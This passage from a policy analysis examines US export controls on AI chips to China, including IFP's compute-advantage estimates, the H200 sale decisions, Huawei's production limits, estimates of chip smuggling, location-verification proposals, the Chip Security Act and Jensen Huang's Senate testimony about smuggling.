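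IFP therefore gave a range of 21 to 49 for the advantage without exports or smuggling. The earlier figure of 31 used the measure in BIS's rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits and so uses the B300's FP4 speed. Measured in FP8, a B300 scores a third less, which makes Chinese chips count for 50 percent more by comparison and lowers the ratio from 31 to 21. If American firms use FP4 fully, the ratio rises. IFP assumed that about 70 percent of new American compute could benefit, including all of Nvidia's chips and about half of Google's. Tripling the value of that 70 percent multiplies the total by 2.4, which raises the ratio from 21 to about 49.

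With unlimited H200 sales, the advantage would shrink to between 1.3 and 4.0 in FP8, or between 2.1 and 6.7 in FP4. The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2, a mismatch IFP had not corrected by late August 2026. H200 sales would reduce the American lead somewhat less than B30A sales, because the same money spent on H200s buys only about 70 percent as much training performance.

IFP estimated Blackwell's inference advantage over the H200 at about 1.7 times, far below the 30 times that Nvidia advertised. It divided Nvidia's figure by 2 because the comparison assumed FP4, by 3.5 because the comparison used a network setup that handicaps the H200, and by 2.5 because H200s are cheaper. The networking adjustment is the least certain, since it relies on large Hopper systems that Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Without those systems, IFP's experts put Blackwell's advantage at 2.5 to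 5 times for typical large models. There was more direct evidence that Hoppers still mattered for training, since 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used them.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Watney made a similar point about American software in 2019, when he worked at the R Street Institute. Mark Dalton of R Street now applies it to hardware in *Trump takes a new cut of American tech profits*, saying that controls on advanced chips give Chinese companies "an imperative" to develop their own, which other countries would then buy as well. Huang has likewise warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s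 Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*, 2026).

Others worry about the effect on American companies. Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepts in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that the US government should keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. But Castro argues that sweeping restrictions would weaken American chipmakers and give Beijing the home market it wants for Chinese ones.

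How much revenue a ban costs depends on whether chipmakers can expand production. If their factories are full, Nvidia can use the same capacity to make chips for other buyers and loses little. If they can make more, a ban costs Nvidia sales, but selling to China takes no chips away from American customers. So IFP's warning that American buyers will go short and the industry's warning about lost revenue can't both be fully right. Because chips have been scarce in 2026, IFP's warning looks more relevant.

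Part of the disagreement is about how big a lead is enough. Huang told the senators that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country. A four-to-one advantage would satisfy that. IFP wants the largest lead possible, because compute lets American firms run more experiments, support more AI companies and serve more users. But it doesn't estimate how much American models would lose if the advantage fell from 31-to-1 to 4-to-1. Transformer estimates that a tenfold advantage has produced a lead of about seven months in model capabilities, which suggests that a large change in compute may change the length of the lead fairly modestly.

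Some think tank researchers reportedly fear that Nvidia will retaliate if they publish work against its interests. The rumored retaliation includes hostile press articles and attempts to get people fired. Nobody has produced proof of wrongdoing, but the fear could keep some critics quiet.

### Could Huawei fill the gap?

IFP's main reply to the case for selling is that a lack of factories, rather than customers, limits Huawei's chip sales. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales don't displace Huawei's, and each American chip adds to China's total.

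According to the October report, the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's quality-adjusted capacity for making advanced processor dies in 2025. An estimated 5 to 20 percent of Huawei's dies worked, compared with perhaps 60 to 80 percent of Blackwell dies, which widens the gap to around 170-fold. China was even further behind in memory. IFP expected it to make enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, equivalent to 55,000 B300s. Every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts were known to have taken apart contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened. China may therefore not yet have been making these chips in volume by itself.

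This is a good answer for the next year or two. Over a longer period, customers also matter because skilled users help a chipmaker improve its software. IFP concedes in a note to the December report that a complete ban could push leading labs such as DeepSeek toward Huawei chips, and that their engineers would make the chips easier to use. It answers that Beijing had already forced DeepSeek to work with Huawei, which led to a failed training run, and that better software is little use without more chips.

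In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, disputed the claim that controls drive Chinese chipmaking. He pointed out that China came to dominate or master solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and other industries without comparable American controls, and that its push for self-reliance began before the chip rules. This shows that Beijing would have built a chip industry anyway, though the controls may still affect how hard it tries. The stronger point is that trying hard is not enough while China can't buy the machines it needs.

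So IFP's case against selling chips depends on separate controls on chipmaking equipment. IFP wants to ban all exports of deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines to China. The Dutch company ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers an older model, the NXT:1980, that is good enough to make advanced AI processors and memory. China had only a prototype of its own. IFP expects China to take many years to catch up, because ASML took many years to go from its first commercial machine of this type, sold in 2003, to the versions TSMC used for its first 7-nanometer chips in 2018. For memory, IFP wants sellers to check that buyers are known American or allied companies with a real need for it.

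But much of this equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Feith told the Senate in June 2026 that negotiations with allies had not yet produced results and that China was still buying enormous amounts of it. The longer these purchases continue, the weaker the argument that Huawei can't make enough chips will become.

### The decisions and the deliveries

Trump refused to sell the B30A in November 2025, soon after IFP's first report. In December, shortly after the second, news broke that the Commerce Department would allow the H200. Huang had lobbied for the H200 for months. IFP got the outcome it wanted only on the B30A, and neither decision is much evidence of how much influence it had.

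In January 2026, BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case. The conditions include third-party testing and assurances about supply to American customers, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld its own approval. Feith reported that none of the chips had arrived by April. In July, the Commerce official in charge of export controls told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, writes that American licenses are understood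 to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of those must stay outside mainland China.

By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and intermediaries had brought in smaller numbers. Two unnamed people told Reuters that another 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, enough for about 60,000 H200s at $40,000 each. It has since stopped these shipments and has no current plans to resume them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

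By IFP's October measure, an H200 counts as about a quarter of a B300. If five companies have each received 10,000 H200s, the deliveries equal about 13,000 B300s and lower the 31-to-1 ratio only to about 29 to 1. If the 600,000 chips exist and Beijing lets them in, they would nearly double China's supply for the year and cut the ratio to about 16 to 1. The approval has done little harm to the American lead so far, mostly because of a decision in Beijing.

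IFP did not expect that decision to last. In October 2025, when China was already blocking purchases of the H20, it predicted that such limits would "likely be short-lived or reduced in scope" if Beijing cared about falling further behind. IFP was wrong about how long the limits would last, since they are still in place more than a year later, but partly right about their scope, which has narrowed a little. Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy some H200s for training, but wanted them to favor Chinese chips for inference.

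IFP was more accurate about Chinese companies. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Buyers were willing to pay far more than the 50 percent premium in IFP's calculation, which they would hardly do if Huawei could supply them. Beijing's refusal of chips that its companies badly want also weakens the argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology, because a government that does this is not going to let them stay dependent.

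The Huawei estimates are harder to check. High prices are consistent with low Chinese output, but the import limits could also explain them. Feith gave the Senate IFP's figures, 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, as evidence that Huawei would make only 1 to 2 percent as much computing power. He cited them eight months after IFP published them and gave no newer count, so his testimony is evidence that the figures reached policymakers in Washington, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. He used them to support several bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress advance notice of sensitive chip sales and a chance to block them. Castro objects that this would expose even lawful sales to political uncertainty.

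## Chip smuggling and the enforcement of export controls

IFP's estimate of a 31-to-1 compute advantage assumes that an export ban keeps every controlled chip out of China. Smugglers were already getting around the ban in 2024, and nobody knows how many chips they smuggled into China. Even modest smuggling would lower the ratio a lot.

### How the chips get through

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone uses it. One company builds it into a server, another may distribute the server, and a data center or cloud company buys it. These sales can be legal if the buyers are in countries where American companies may sell. Someone breaks the law if they then send the server on to China without a license.

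The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* in 2025. Fist has also worked at IFP, but this is not an IFP paper. Grunewald and Fist think smugglers mainly use two routes. Some set up shell companies in third countries and buy fairly small quantities from resellers. Others run a real cloud company as a front, order much larger quantities from server builders or chipmakers, and ship part of the order to China. This kind of front is hard to detect because a cloud company has a believable reason to buy thousands of chips.

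BIS has few ways to track a chip after its first sale. Its enforcement budget was about $55 million a year, while smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases reported in the press. Adjusted for inflation, the budget had shrunk, even though BIS took on many new controls on Russia and China in 2022.

Chinese developers can also use American chips without smuggling them, by renting time on servers in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, complained about this in December 2026, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Better policing of smugglers would not stop these rentals, because the chips never enter China.

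### How many chips?

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but they think the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired for training that year and 6 percent of what it acquired for inference.

Six news outlets had independently found large-scale smuggling. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, and Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied around 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that this count is weak evidence, since sellers can exaggerate and several brokers may advertise the same chips.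 They also point out that only two of 22 notable Chinese models with known hardware were trained on Chinese chips. But Nvidia sold some chips to China legally, so this mostly shows that Chinese developers wanted American hardware.

They estimated the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible inputs. The inputs included the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They based these on real cases where they could, but the range is wide because there were few cases to use.

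IFP used the central estimate in its October 2025 report on the B30A. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they equaled about 37,000 B300s, or 4 percent of American production in 2024. IFP assumed that smugglers would take the same 4 percent in 2026, which comes to 276,000 B300-equivalents. Adding these to China's own 167,000 gives:

6,890,000 × 0.75 ÷ (167,000 + 276,000) ≈ 11.7

The advantage is 11.2 if chipmakers can't make extra chips to replace the smuggled ones. IFP did not calculate the ratio for the rest of the CNAS range, but the same method gives these results:

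| Chips smuggled in 2024 | Same share of US output in 2026, in B300-equivalents | US compute advantage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 28 |
| 140,000 | 276,000 | 12 |
| 300,000 | 591,000 | 7 |

Uncertainty about smuggling alone moves the advantage under a ban from 28 down to 7 or lower. IFP's assumption that smugglers take a constant share of American production is also doubtful. Production was growing so fast that 4 percent of it in 2026 equals about a million H100s, more than seven times the 2024 estimate. Smugglers have a strong incentive to expand, but their network of buyers, fronts and shipping routes may not grow as fast as TSMC's output. If they moved only as much computing power in 2026 as in 2024, the advantage would be about 25.

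### Checking where a chip is

Grunewald and Fist make six recommendations. Chipmakers and distributors should vet their buyers more carefully and tell BIS how they do it. BIS should require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or resells a controlled chip. Intelligence agencies should help the Commerce Department identify smugglers. Congress should reward whistleblowers and let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty. It should also raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House requested for fiscal 2026. Grunewald and Fist expect fines to cover the extra cost, though foreign shell companies may be hard to fine.

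Their remaining recommendation, location verification, has caused the most argument. A trusted server sends the chip a short message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. If someone moved a chip from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds. Delaying the reply makes a chip look farther away, but it can look nearer only if another device answers in its place.

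In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of IFP proposes using this technology to make export controls more selective. A ban on sales to China works only if the government also restricts sales to the countries where smugglers buy chips, and by early 2025 all but 18 countries faced some form of restriction. Burga thinks such broad limits hurt American companies and encourage foreign buyers to look elsewhere, so he wants the rules to depend on how secure the chip is.

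At the time, a company in a country under partial restrictions could import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year, worth about $42.5 million, without a license. No limit applied to the country's total, so smugglers could multiply the allowance by creating more companies. Burga proposed cutting the allowance to 200 per company in countries where he thought diversion was likely, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. Chips with approved security features would keep the limit of 1,700. Manufacturers would have to prove that the features worked, because BIS lacked the staff to test them. He would not give China easier access even to these chips, because a government with physical control of them might get around the protections.

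Burga's approach is closer to the narrow tailoring that Watney asked for in 2019 than a blanket ban is. But it rewards secure chips only if there is a restriction to relax, and the Trump administration decided within months to cancel Biden's January 2025 rule. The general idea still reached Congress, where the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested that security features could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries.

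### Would it work?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

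Nvidia's own products support Foster's argument. By December 2025 the company had built software that shows which country a Blackwell chip is in (APH Networks, *Nvidia Develops Location Tech for Blackwell Chips*). A year later it announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Cost and feasibility therefore look like weak objections to a basic location check.

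Burga argues that a ping reveals no sensitive data and locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but it may not show which country a chip is in if it is in Hanoi, about 100 miles from the Chinese border. Some of the other features he suggests could slow a chip down or stop it from working without a valid license. Foster's original plan would also have kept unlicensed chips from starting up. Foreign buyers have much more reason to fear that the US government or a hacker could disable their chips than to fear a location check.

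China's internet regulator has already exploited this fear. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its chips had location tracking and remote shutdown. Some industry groups worry that tracking would reduce American sales abroad. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that companies supporting the requirement deny this, and that other supporters argue it would make sales to countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia safer. For now, buyers who dislike tracking have few alternatives, because Huawei cannot even meet demand in China.

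Smugglers could take a chip offline. Burga replies that BIS would notice when the chip stopped responding, and that faking a location would probably require extracting a secret key from each chip, which is difficult to do for thousands of them. This is a good answer to large-scale faking, but a chip can also stop responding because it has broken or its owner has switched it off, so someone would have to inspect the data center in person. BIS could use location checks to decide where to send its inspectors, but it would still need enough of them.

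### The Chip Security Act

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised stronger enforcement of the chip controls. Supporters of the Chip Security Act say the bill carries out the plan by requiring location verification, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Representative Bill Huizenga had introduced the bill two months before the plan came out. IFP later cited it as an example of the strong enforcement that its 31-to-1 scenario would require.

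The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make exporters track advanced chips. The draft that Newsroom America describes allows tracking through inspections, company attestations or pings. The bill's effect would depend on which method Commerce chose, because some are much weaker than others. A front company, for example, would readily lie in an attestation about where its chips are.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, apparently in the same case, gave the Chip Security Act new urgency. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week later, by voice vote according to Bloomberg Government and by 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us'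 *Chip Security Act* page.

These are allegations, but they help in judging the smuggling estimates. At IFP's estimated server price, $2.5 billion buys about 38,000 B300s. One successful scheme of that size in a year would lower the American advantage from 31 to about 25. IFP's 4 percent assumption would require about seven such schemes. Large cases clearly exist, but the public record shows far fewer than IFP's assumption requires.

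Congress also took up the whistleblower idea. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who tell BIS about illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Warner's office.

By July, the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act were expected to be included in the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on December 3. The version of the OVERWATCH Act that Faisal describes would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and address remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

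The package would bring the law close to IFP's positions on chips, but Congress had not passed it by December 4. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from the defense bill, but this time the company was in a much weaker position. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) attributes the bills' revival to Nvidia's troubles, which explain the timing better than the influence of any think tank paper does.

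### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American officials have reportedly investigated whether it helped Chinese companies evade export controls.

In May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's largest systems weighs nearly two tons, according to Fortune. But weight does little to stop a front company from ordering servers and shipping them as ordinary freight. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgment of smuggling. His statement settles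 the question of whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't improve estimates of how much occurs.

Huang said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and that the chips had reached China through "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, where chips could sit in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Huang said Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed did not want every box inspected, and Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to the company. Location checks could not have located the boxed chips, because they had no power. But regular checks would have shown Nvidia which chips had never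 responded, without anyone opening a box.
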